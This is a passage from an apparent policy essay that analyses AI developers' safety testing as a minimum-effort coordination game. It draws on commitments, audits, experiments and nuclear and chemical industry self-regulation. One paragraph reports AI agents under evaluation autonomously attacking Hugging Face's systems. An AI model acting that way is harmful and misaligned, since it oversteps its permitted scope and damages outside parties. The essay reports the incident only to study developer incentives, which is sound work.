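In the wider theory, when there are at least four players, any outcome can be an equilibrium under some set of rules, even one in which three developers test at 40 and the fourth at 0. The paper rightly calls this construction highly artificial, since the players' rules in it have nothing to do with their own payoffs. But it means that the good outcome depends on limiting the rules that players can submit, or on players choosing sensible ones. A contract could impose such a limit by letting each developer choose only a ceiling, up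 to which it promises to match the others.

### One commitment for everybody

In a simpler arrangement without individual rules, each developer proposes a level of effort, and the lowest proposal binds all four. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* likens its matching rule to such uniform commitments, which Martin Weitzman (2014) and Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) have supported for climate negotiations.

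The arrangement helps even when the underlying problem is the temptation to free-ride. In the version of the developers' game where the bonus depends on average effort, no developer would commit to any testing by itself. Under a common commitment, everyone earns 200 + m when the lowest proposal is m. The developer with the lowest proposal gains 1 for each unit it adds, because raising its proposal raises everyone's effort along with its own. The common commitment therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which the lowest proposal decides the result and all the players want it to be high.

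Conditional commitments make coordination easier than in the ordinary minimum-effort game, because each developer tests only as much as the lowest proposal requires. If one developer proposes 40 and another proposes 10, both test at 10 and the first wastes no effort. Proposing 40 is therefore never worse than proposing less. The closest laboratory evidence comes from the rounds of van Huyck and colleagues' experiment in which effort was free. Nearly all the students chose the maximum in those rounds.

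Getting developers to join is a harder problem than the proposals. If three developers bind themselves to 40 and the fourth stays out, the fourth earns 380 under the average rule by not testing, compared with 240 as a member. Making the agreement void unless all four join solves this. Staying out then earns only 200, because nobody tests without an agreement, so joining is better. Under the minimum rule, a developer gains nothing by staying out, but the same clause is still needed to protect the members from one that stays at 0.

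For games with a temptation to free-ride, the paper also considers individual commitments to match the average effort of the others, rounded down. Suppose three developers make this commitment under the average rule and the fourth never tests. Starting from 40, each of the three sees two others at 40 and one at 0, an average of 26.7, and drops to 20. The average then falls to 13.3 and 6.7, so they drop to 10 and then to 0. The free-rider ends up with 200, less than the 240 it would get by cooperating fully. If the commitments rounded up instead, a developer could test at 30 while the others stayed at 40, and it would earn 275.

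### The cost of an agreement

Somebody has to draft a commitment, persuade the others to accept it and pay for enforcement. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) includes these costs in an evolutionary model in which strategies compete in a population. A player who proposes an agreement pays a fixed cost to arrange it. Others may refuse the agreement, accept and keep it, or accept and then break it. Those who break it must compensate a partner who kept it. Some players accept any proposal but never make one, and so avoid the arrangement cost.

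The firms in this model choose between two technologies and do best by choosing different ones. One technology is more profitable, so a firm that takes the other needs a side payment, and much of the analysis is about how large that payment should be. The minimum-effort game needs no side payment because everyone prefers the same equilibrium. The other two parts of the model, enforcement and the cost of arranging commitments, carry over more easily. Ogbo and colleagues report that commitments are effective in their coordination game only if enforcement is strong enough and the benefit justifies the cost of arranging them, as earlier work on cooperation had found.

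An agreement that raises each of the four developers' payoffs from 0 to 40 is worth 160 to the group but only 40 to each developer. If one developer has to pay the whole cost of arranging it, none will pay more than 40, even though the group would gain at any cost below 160. If the proposer sees an even chance that all the others will accept, it will pay at most 20. Each developer would also prefer someone else to make the proposal. Sharing the cost equally removes most of this difficulty, although the developers would first have to agree to share it.

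A fee for joining also brings back a little of the original risk. Suppose that each developer pays a non-refundable 5 to submit a commitment to match, and that the agreement takes effect only if all four submit one. A developer that joins ends up with 235 if the others join too and 195 if any of them doesn't, so joining is worthwhile if it thinks there is at least a 12.5% chance that all three will join. Without an agreement, it would have to be 83% sure that all three will test at 40, which is a much harder condition to meet. A fee of 30 would raise the 12.5% threshold to 75% and remove most of the agreement's advantage.

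Compensation can make up for uncertain commitments. If one developer breaks its promise and tests at 0 while the other three test at 40, each of the three loses its whole outlay of 200. If the developer that broke its promise has to repay them in full, a total of 600, testing at 40 becomes as safe for the others as testing at 0. Partial repayment helps less than one might expect. If each would get back 100, a developer still needs to be 71% sure that the other three will keep their promises, and if each would get back 150, it needs to be 56% sure.

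## What others must be able to verify

To claim compensation for a broken promise, a developer must show that another developer broke it. Verification also matters earlier, when each developer decides how far to rely on the others' commitments.

### How reliable a commitment must be

Suppose all four developers have publicly committed to testing at 40. Each honours its commitment with probability q, independently of the others, and tests at 0 if it doesn't. A developer deciding whether to honour its own commitment can use the break-even rule, with the others' reliability in place of its confidence in them. Testing at 40 pays if

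q^(n−1) ≥ c/b.

At a ratio of 5/6, the thresholds are again 0.941 for four developers and 0.980 for ten. Four developers can therefore tolerate about one broken commitment in 17, and ten can tolerate about one in 50.

Below the threshold, doubt about commitments gives developers a reason to break them. At 90% reliability, for example, each of the four developers does better by breaking its own commitment, and each knows that the others can work this out too. All four could sign in good faith and still end up at 0 because each suspects that the others will lose confidence.

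Many breaches would be smaller than this. Suppose a developer that breaks its commitment tests at 30. Testing at 40 then earns 180 if someone falls short, so it beats testing at 0 as long as the chance that all three others comply is at least 1/3. But testing at 30 earns a certain 230, so going up to 40 is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 5/6. Fear of even a small shortfall is therefore a reason to cut testing to 30, and a group that expects 30 may soon worry about 20. To prevent this, a check has to be precise enough to distinguish 30 from 40.

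### What an audit adds

Suppose each developer is thought 80% likely to comply. The chance that the other three all comply is then 51%, and testing at 40 earns only 123 on average. Now suppose an auditor examines every developer, catching 80% of violators and wrongly flagging 5% of those who comply. Out of 100 such developers, the auditor would report as follows.

| | Clean report | Flagged | Total |
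|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Violating | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 80 developers with a clean report, 76 comply, so a clean report raises the probability of compliance from 80% to 95%. If all three others have clean reports, the chance that all of them comply is 86%. That is just above the 83% a developer needs, and testing at 40 now earns 206 on average.

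The same audit isn't good enough for ten developers. Clean reports on the other nine leave only a 63% chance that all nine comply. The auditor would have to catch about 93% of violators, or a second auditor with independent errors would have to confirm each clean report. That confirmation would raise the probability that each developer complies to 98.9%.

False alarms also matter more in a larger group. A flagged developer is only 20% likely to be complying, so after a single flag, testing at 40 is not worth the risk. If everyone complies, the auditor has a 14% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of three other developers, and a 37% chance with nine others. A large group therefore needs a way to re-examine flagged developers.

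An audit that only provides information isn't worth much. The other three developers all get clean reports about half the time. A developer that tests at 40 only when this happens has an expected payoff of 203, compared with 200 if it never tests. The developer also needs to see the reports before it spends its own money.

The audit is more useful if it changes what developers do. If flagged developers pay a fine F, a violator expects to pay 0.80F and a complying developer 0.05F, so honouring a commitment saves 0.75F on average. If a developer thinks the others are 80% reliable, a fine of about 103 is enough to make it honour its own commitment. The others face the same fine, so they become more reliable too, and a smaller fine would then be enough to keep everyone at 40. No fine would help if the auditor flagged violators and complying developers equally often.

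### When failures share a cause

These calculations assume that developers fail independently. Suppose instead that each is still 95% reliable, but most of the 5% risk comes from a 4% chance that a single event, such as a scramble for market share, makes them all break their commitments at once. The chance that all the others comply is then 93% for three others and 87% for nine. Ten developers now pass the test that they failed when failures were independent, because when failures coincide, there are fewer occasions on which any developer fails.

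Shared failures by the auditor have the opposite effect. Suppose the auditor uses the same method on every developer, and it has an 80% chance of finding every violator and a 20% chance of finding none. False alarms stay at 5%. A single clean report still means a 95% chance of compliance. But the chance that all the developers comply is 83.1% after three clean reports, which is slightly too low, and 41% after nine. With independent errors, those figures were 85.7% and 63%. A long run of clean reports is partly evidence that the auditor's method doesn't work. Auditors who use different methods would make such a run more convincing.

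### Watching one another

Developers might need no auditor if they could watch each other directly. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, tested this kind of monitoring with 180 students at Chapman University, in 30 groups of six that stayed together for ten rounds. Students chose efforts from 1 to 7, with the same payoffs as in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, except that each unit of the minimum effort was worth $0.25 instead of $0.20. The ratio of cost to benefit was therefore 0.4, so a student needed about 83% confidence in each of the other five to justify high effort.

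In each round, the students had 60 seconds to set their effort. It started at 1 and they could raise or lower it as often as they liked, but only the final setting counted. In ten groups, students saw all the others' current settings. In another ten, students were placed in an imaginary circle and saw only their two neighbours' settings. In the remaining ten, students saw no one else's setting until the round was over. After each round, all 30 groups learned everyone's final effort.

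| Visible during the round | Groups that reached the best outcome | Average minimum, last five rounds | Average total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five others | 8 of 10 | 5.7 | $12.37 |
| Two neighbours | 4 of 10 | 4.0 | $10.00 |
| Nobody | 5 of 10 | 3.3 | $8.59 |

With only ten groups of each kind, a gap as large as 8 to 5 could easily arise by chance. The averages over all ten rounds are better evidence. Groups that could see everyone had a significantly higher minimum effort and higher earnings than groups that could see nobody. Seeing two neighbours made no significant difference to either.

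Full visibility let players try for the best outcome with little risk. In one group, five students chose 7 within 11 seconds. When the sixth was still at 1 after 20 seconds, many of the others lowered their effort before it reduced their payoffs. The same happened in the second and third rounds. In the fourth, the sixth student went to 7 after ten seconds, and the group stayed at the best outcome from then on. In an ordinary minimum-effort game, each failed attempt would have reduced the five students' payoffs.

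None of this required a binding commitment. A student could drop from 7 to 1 in the last second, whereas in the revision games of the previous section, an early post is credible because the player may never get another chance to change it. Seeing others' choices still helped, since a student who sees five others at 7 has no reason to choose a lower number. Visibility alone helps less when players are tempted to free-ride. Deck and Nikiforakis describe an experiment by Dorsey on contributions to a public good, in which watching others in real time significantly raised contributions only when players could not take their contributions back and the good required a minimum total.

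### Why partial observation failed

Deck and Nikiforakis had expected the circle to help at least a little, because information can travel around it. A student whose neighbour is at 7 might infer that the neighbour's other neighbour is at 7 too. But the neighbour may have moved to 7 to encourage someone still at 1. Deck and Nikiforakis call this doubt about how to interpret a visible choice "information uncertainty".

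The doubt was most damaging in the last few seconds. In the fourth round, one circle had reached high effort when a student cut back with three seconds left. Both neighbours reacted, then their neighbours did, and by the deadline four of the six had dropped from 7 to 1. The student farthest from the first had no time to respond. The group had similar panics in two later rounds.

In the first five rounds, average effort fell during the final ten seconds in every group with any real-time view. In the last five rounds, it still fell in 8 of the 10 circles but in only 2 of the 10 groups with a full view. Students who could see everyone had learned that the others would keep their effort steady, while those in the circles still had to guess about the three people they couldn't see.

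Two groups failed despite full visibility, and in each, a single student seems to have kept lowering their effort shortly before the deadline. A developer that can cut its testing after the last inspection poses the same problem, so the effort that others verify has to be close to the final effort or hard to reduce later.

### A slightly unreliable view of the first mover

The students' screens were always accurate, but if a developer moves first, the report that others receive about its testing may occasionally be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing a first move can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

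His argument concerns equilibria in which nobody randomises. In such an equilibrium the follower is certain what the leader will do. Because reports can be wrong, the follower treats any report of a different choice as an error and ignores it. The leader's choice therefore doesn't influence the follower, and the two may as well be choosing at the same time. If reports are at all noisy and the follower always has a single best reply, the equilibria without randomisation are exactly those of the simultaneous game.

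Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding randomisation. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which players randomise a little and the follower takes the report into account. As the noise shrinks, the outcome of this equilibrium approaches the one the leader could get if the follower saw the commitment perfectly. Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of how players choose among equilibria, which predicts that they will choose this one.

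Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute in an experiment with students in Berlin. In their two-player game, the leader earned 4.80 marks by committing to an action that the follower then went along with, and 3.20 marks in the only equilibrium without randomisation. The report of the leader's action was wrong 1% of the time in some sessions and 10% in others. At 1%, 19 of 20 leaders chose the committing action in the fifth and last round. At 10%, leaders began more cautiously, but 9 of 11 chose it by the tenth round of a longer session. Leaders learned to rely on followers believing the reports, which they mostly did. When the committing action was reported, followers responded as though the leader hadn't taken it in only 16 of 212 cases.

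Other theoretical work gives Bagwell more support. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, examined a wide range of learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* considers followers who see accurately but pay a small cost to look. A follower who is already sure of the leader's action won't pay, so the leader's commitment again has no value unless players are less than fully rational. This is a practical worry for any scheme in which developers must pay to inspect one another.

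### Noise in the minimum-effort game

Bagwell's result is less of a problem here because a developer whose partner tests at 40 gains nothing by secretly abandoning its own commitment. In Huck and Müller's game, a leader whose follower had gone along with the commitment could earn 6.40 marks by secretly abandoning it. The follower had reason to suspect this, and noise made it harder to detect.

When two developers move in sequence and the second sees the first's effort perfectly, the only believable outcome is that both test at 40. If the second's observation is noisy, that outcome is still possible but no longer guaranteed, because the equilibria of the simultaneous game return. In these equilibria, both developers choose the same effort, which can be any of the five levels. Both can stay at 0, with the second dismissing any report of testing as a mistake. Both can also test at 40, with the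 second dismissing any report of a shortfall.

The same holds for four developers. If everyone expects the others to test at 40 and treats contrary reports as errors, nobody gains by testing less. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show more generally that at least one outcome of the game without noise remains an outcome when the noise is small. Their result excludes games with certain special payoffs, and the minimum-effort game has many tied payoffs, so the direct argument is safer.

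When reports are reasonably accurate, the bad equilibrium also requires a follower who was already nearly certain that the leader did nothing. Suppose two developers can test only at 0 or 40, and reports are wrong 1% of the time. A report that the first tested at 40 is enough to persuade the second if the second already thought there was at least a 5% chance of that. If reports are wrong 10% of the time, the second must have thought the chance was at least 36%.

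With several followers, it helps if they all receive the same report. Suppose one developer leads and the other three do whatever their reports indicate. If each gets a separate report, a wrong report does the same harm as an unresponsive follower, so the leader can again accept an error rate of only about 6%. If all three read a single public report, the leader can accept up to 17%, because an error then misleads all the followers at once instead of each separately.

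### The chemical industry

Outside the laboratory, companies in some industries have tried to verify one another's safety efforts. They share an interest in avoiding accidents, because the public blames the whole industry for any one company's accident. The Oil & Gas Journal reported that, after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, a US presidential commission concluded that the oil industry's reputation depends on its "lowest-performing members". That resembles a minimum-effort game, although some of the costs of an accident fall only on the company that had it.

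The US chemical industry faced this problem after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the program's first years. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check these reports, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

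The commitments were also hard to verify because they did not specify a level of effort. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left each company to choose how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. An honest auditor could have confirmed that every member complied without learning which ones were making a serious effort.

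King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and type of production. The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their sector. Afterwards, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members in one analysis, but the gap was not statistically significant in another that controlled for lasting differences between companies. They found no sign in either analysis that the programme had sped up members' progress.

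This is good evidence that an unverified commitment without penalties can leave behaviour unchanged even when an entire industry signs it. We can't tell from it which missing element mattered most, since every member had the same vague codes, self-assessment and lack of penalties. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Routine emissions are also a poor measure of the effort that prevents another Bhopal, and the evidence on accidents is less discouraging. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, and later researchers list it among the studies that found benefits from self-regulation.

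From 2005, the programme required members to obtain third-party certification, a change that comes close to a test of verification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found the same for emissions at 821 plants. King is more positive in the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he writes that verification and a new disciplinary system seem to have helped. His evidence is that members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

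Serious accidents are rare, so a study could miss a real improvement. But the two null results are a reason not to assume that every outside check is enough. If the certifier confirms only that a company has the right procedures, other companies still don't know how much effort it is making.

### Nuclear power plants

US nuclear operators went further after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a title that could also describe a weakest-link game, Rees (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to trace how the industry's safety practices changed, and credits INPO with much of the improvement.

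INPO's reviews are highly critical but private. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), chief executives meet several times a year and must attend a meeting on the plant evaluations. The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

Secrecy from the public need not weaken such a system in a minimum-effort game, because the other players are the ones who need the information. A meeting that every chief executive must attend gives them something close to the full view that players had in Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment. Each executive learns how the weakest plants are doing and knows that the others have learned it too. Under Responsible Care, by contrast, a member's self-assessment went to the association.

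INPO also had the backing of a powerful regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They note that the nuclear industry had other advantages over the chemical industry, including fewer companies and less competition between them. They propose from this comparison that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders".

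Rees's interviews can show how peer inspection worked and why people in the industry took it seriously, but not how much safer it made the plants, because every US nuclear operator went through the same changes at the same time, under the same regulator. If the operators mainly mistrusted one another, the inspections might have been enough by themselves. If they were tempted to save money at the others' expense, the threat of a shutdown probably accounted for much of any improvement. Because the industry had both inspections and a regulator that could close plants, we can't tell from its record which explanation is right.

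## When safety testing is a minimum-effort game

What commitments can achieve among AI developers, as among nuclear operators, depends on whether they neglect safety because they don't trust the others to be careful or because they could gain by being less careful than the others. Safety testing is a minimum-effort game for AI developers only if a serious failure at the least careful one harms them all, and if none can gain more by testing less than its rivals than it loses through that harm.

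### Does one developer's failure hurt the others?

A failure at one developer could harm the others in several ways. A model that attacks computer systems might damage systems that other developers depend on. Customers who can't tell careful developers from careless ones might avoid them all. Governments might respond with rules for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes lost public trust in the industry as a "shared downside" that gives companies a reason to cooperate, and cites nuclear operators' response to the Three Mile Island accident.

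In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) describes this as the first publicly documented case of AI systems autonomously carrying out a cyberattack on an organisation outside the experiment. A minimum-effort game requires harm to the other developers, but the documented harm fell on an outsider, and the attack alone doesn't show that any other developer lost customers, money or freedom to operate. The attack also happened during an evaluation, so "effort" has to include containing the tests as well as running them.

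Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Hassabis and Amodei had already said in January that they would favour a pause or slowdown if their competitors joined in, so the September statements are weak evidence of a spillover from the attack.

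Public opinion is similarly ambiguous evidence. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that 63% of Americans told the pollster Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, a figure that came from an AI agent's search. This suggests that people worry about AI in general, but not that one company's failure makes them distrust the others. A failure could even help rivals if customers can tell the companies apart and switch.

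Harm to outsiders is therefore documented, but harm to rival developers is still a plausible guess, supported mainly by the experience of other industries. Nobody has measured b for AI developers.

### A private return and a racing gain

The four-developer example has so far left out two incentives. Testing may bring a developer a private return, s per unit, for instance from customers who pay more for a safer product or from lawsuits it avoids. Skipping tests may bring a racing gain, r per unit, because the developer gets ahead of its rivals. With both included, a developer earns

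u = 200 + b·min(all four efforts) − c·(own effort) + s·(own effort) + r·(others' average effort − own effort).

One more unit of testing costs c, forgoes r and returns s. It also earns b if it raises the group's minimum. This gives three cases:

- If s is greater than c + r, testing pays whatever the others do.
- If c + r lies between s and s + b, testing pays only if the others test too, so the developers are in a coordination game.
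- If c + r is greater than s + b, skipping tests pays whatever the others do.

In the coordination game, the break-even probability becomes (c + r − s)/b. The table keeps b at 6 and c at 5.

| Private return s | Racing gain r | Chance needed that all three rivals test | Confidence needed in each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.941 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.971 |
| 0 | 2 | Testing never pays | Testing never pays |
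| 2 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.836 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.941 |
| 6 | 0.5 | Testing always pays | Testing always pays |

Without a private return, any racing gain above 1 turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 2, a developer that skips all testing while the others stay at 40 earns 280, compared with 240 for testing at 40 too, so commitments by the other three no longer give it a reason to test. The threshold is low because the example's payoffs are harsh. With a benefit of 12, the racing gain would have to exceed 7 to create a prisoner's dilemma.

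The dilemma also depends on developers gaining from racing at their rivals' expense. If all four skip equally, none gets ahead, and each earns 200 instead of 240. But skipping a unit of testing might instead earn a developer r whatever its rivals did, for example through earlier sales to new customers. If r were above 1, the four would then earn more if they all skipped than if they all tested, so they would have no reason to agree on testing, even if the public badly needed it.

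Spillovers make the benefit of testing depend on whether the other developers test, but they don't make testing more attractive to the individual developer. Suppose half of the benefit of 6 came from preventing accidents that hurt only the developer responsible. Then b and s would both be 3, and the confidence a developer needs that each rival will test would fall from 0.941 to 0.874. If the whole benefit came from preventing such accidents, testing would be worthwhile whatever the others did.

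There are reasons to expect s to be low. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that market forces, liability and regulation all reward safe products, but probably less in AI than in other industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many harms fall on third parties, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The size of r is less clear. Being first can bring customers, data and talent, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants can learn from the leader's work, and that this advantage may often be larger.

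### Trust and temptation

Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios about AI risks, uses six two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that the race to AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, is a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing isn't in a developer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

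Askell and colleagues cover both possibilities by applying break-even reasoning to two companies that each choose whether to develop their systems responsibly. Several factors then favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome if both defect. In the developers' game, the loss from cooperating alone depends mostly on c, and the gain from defecting alone on r.

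The last factor works slightly differently under the minimum rule, because an accident also hurts a company that tested. The prospect of a worse shared accident can still make cooperation easier. Take two developers with no private return or racing gain, and suppose each loses a further 60 whenever either of them tests at 0. A developer that tests alone is now worse off, but one that skips testing while the other tests also earns 60 less. As a result, the confidence each developer needs that the other will test falls from 0.833 to 0.667.

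Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. This favours penalties when nobody knows which game applies, since reassurance works only in the stag hunt. They also warn that their division into cooperation and defection is too simple, because companies can invest different amounts in safety and may disagree about what counts as breaking an agreement.

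### When only the winner's safety matters

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. Here e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

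A team that slightly reduces its safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en) for n teams, or at full safety if that number is above 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 75% for four. Halving the enmity e lowers the chance for four teams to 50%.

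*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in this model hurts every team equally. But the game is not a minimum-effort game, because the losers' safety has no effect on the outcome. The formula gives a single common safety level, so more optimistic beliefs wouldn't move the teams to a better equilibrium. To reach one, they would need less enmity, fewer competitors or a technology for which skill matters more than risk-taking.

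Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. With the same numbers and four teams, the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 80% if the teams learn their own capabilities or everyone's. This information is about capability, so the result doesn't contradict the case for verifying safety work. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but learning that the rival tests thoroughly can give it a reason to test. An audit of safety testing may also reveal how advanced the model is, so auditors would do well to leave that out of their reports.

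### Voluntary commitments in a race

*To regulate or not* (2019) models two developers competing for a large prize, where a developer that ignores safety moves faster. If only one ignores safety, it reaches the prize alone, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. If both move at the same speed, they share the prize. An accident hurts only the developer that took the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds commitments to this model.

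Suppose unsafe development is 50% faster, and ignore the small earnings along the way. Their payoffs then imply the following.

| Risk of a setback from unsafe development | What the developers face |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both earn more if both are unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | A prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | A stag hunt in which unsafe development is risk dominant |
| Above 78% | A stag hunt in which safe development is risk dominant |

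A coordination problem can therefore arise even if one developer's accidents never affect the others. A careless rival hurts a careful developer by reaching the prize first, so a developer that expects its rival to be careless may as well take the same risk.

In Han and colleagues' model, developers can agree before the race to act safely. An agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that breaks it can be slowed down as a penalty, but one that refuses to sign faces no penalty. In simulations where developers tend to copy successful strategies, the strategy that spreads at intermediate risk is to sign, act safely if the other developer also signs, and punish violators. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the violator, some developers sign and cheat. Results are similar when an outside institution punishes violators.

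In this model, penalising all unsafe development discourages risk-taking even when the risk is low and both developers would do better without safety precautions. Voluntary agreements avoid this because developers who want to take risks can decline to sign. However, the calculation counts only the developers' payoffs, and an attacker's honest refusal to promise safety would not protect someone in Hugging Face's position.

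In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar race. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted more safe choices when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

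Further analysis of 338 players found that they were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with the odds nearly doubling in the fullest models. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns fit a game in which people respond to one another, but they need confirmation because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their original predictions had failed. Each player bore only their own risk, so the experiment is evidence about the fear of losing a race but not about the fear of someone else's accident.

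### Slowing down together

The closest recent parallels to the three payoff cases concern how fast to develop AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, two firms choose their speeds while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the disaster risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint isn't. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. At high risk, restraint is still an equilibrium, but racing all the time isn't.

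The middle range exists because a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits. In one example, restraint becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. At a rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer to slow down together. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it kept racing too, so it doesn't slow down alone.

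In this model, danger comes from the most advanced firm, whereas in a minimum-effort game it comes from the least careful one. The model therefore treats a careless firm that is far behind as harmless. That assumption may fit dangers that appear only at the highest levels of capability, but it doesn't fit cases where a weaker AI system can already do serious damage.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers two firms that can each stop permanently. When the risk is high relative to the profits from going further, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they never go beyond a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever. If each thinks the other is probably a type that never stops, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust that the other is willing to stop, racing and stopping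 immediately are both equilibria.

At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can also keep both firms from stopping, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop can wait for confirmation before stopping itself. Fast enough detection removes this problem. In the later model, firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, and a longer delay before deployment makes it more tempting to secretly abandon a joint slowdown. At intermediate risk, the slowdown can survive only if that delay is short enough. The audits described in the previous section would therefore need to cover models that developers are still using only internally.

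In other models, shared danger does less to restrain developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect a loss from achieving AGI. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, though commitment devices can help in some circumstances. A shared loss restrains a developer only if its own restraint makes the loss less likely. If a rival is certain to cause the disaster anyway, making the disaster worse doesn't change the developer's choice.

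### Accidents that add up

The minimum-effort game is a simplification even when one failure hurts everyone, because a careless developer may avoid a failure by luck. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an alternative, interdependent security, which Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal introduced in 2003. In this model, one party's poor protection raises its neighbours' risk, so parties that decide separately invest less than would be best for the group.

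To see how this differs from a minimum-effort game, suppose a developer has three rivals, and not testing gives it a 20% chance of an accident that would make it lose 1,000. Each rival that doesn't test independently adds a 10% chance of an accident that would make the developer lose the same 1,000, which it can lose only once. Testing removes the developer's own 20% risk. That is worth 200 if all three rivals test, but only about 146 if none does, because a rival's accident may make the developer lose the 1,000 anyway.

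Now suppose that testing costs the four developers 155, 170, 185 and 195. If nobody tests, nobody wants to start. But if the fourth commits to testing, the value of testing rises to 162 for the others, so the first joins in. That raises the value to 180 for the second and third, so the second joins. The value for the third is then 200, so it joins too. The fourth now gains from testing even without its commitment. Heal and Kunreuther called this kind of chain reaction tipping.

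One commitment can't start such a chain in the minimum-effort game if everybody is sure that the others will stay at 0. When accidents add up, each additional careful developer immediately makes testing a little more valuable, so a commitment can lead others to test even if they don't expect the rest of the group to do so.

This only works if accidents are fairly likely. If each careless rival adds a 1% chance of the loss instead of 10%, three of them reduce the value of testing by just 3%. Each developer's choice then hardly depends on the others', and a commitment would rarely change anyone's decision. Developers would still test too little, because each ignores the harm it might do to the rest, but the remedy would be liability or regulation.

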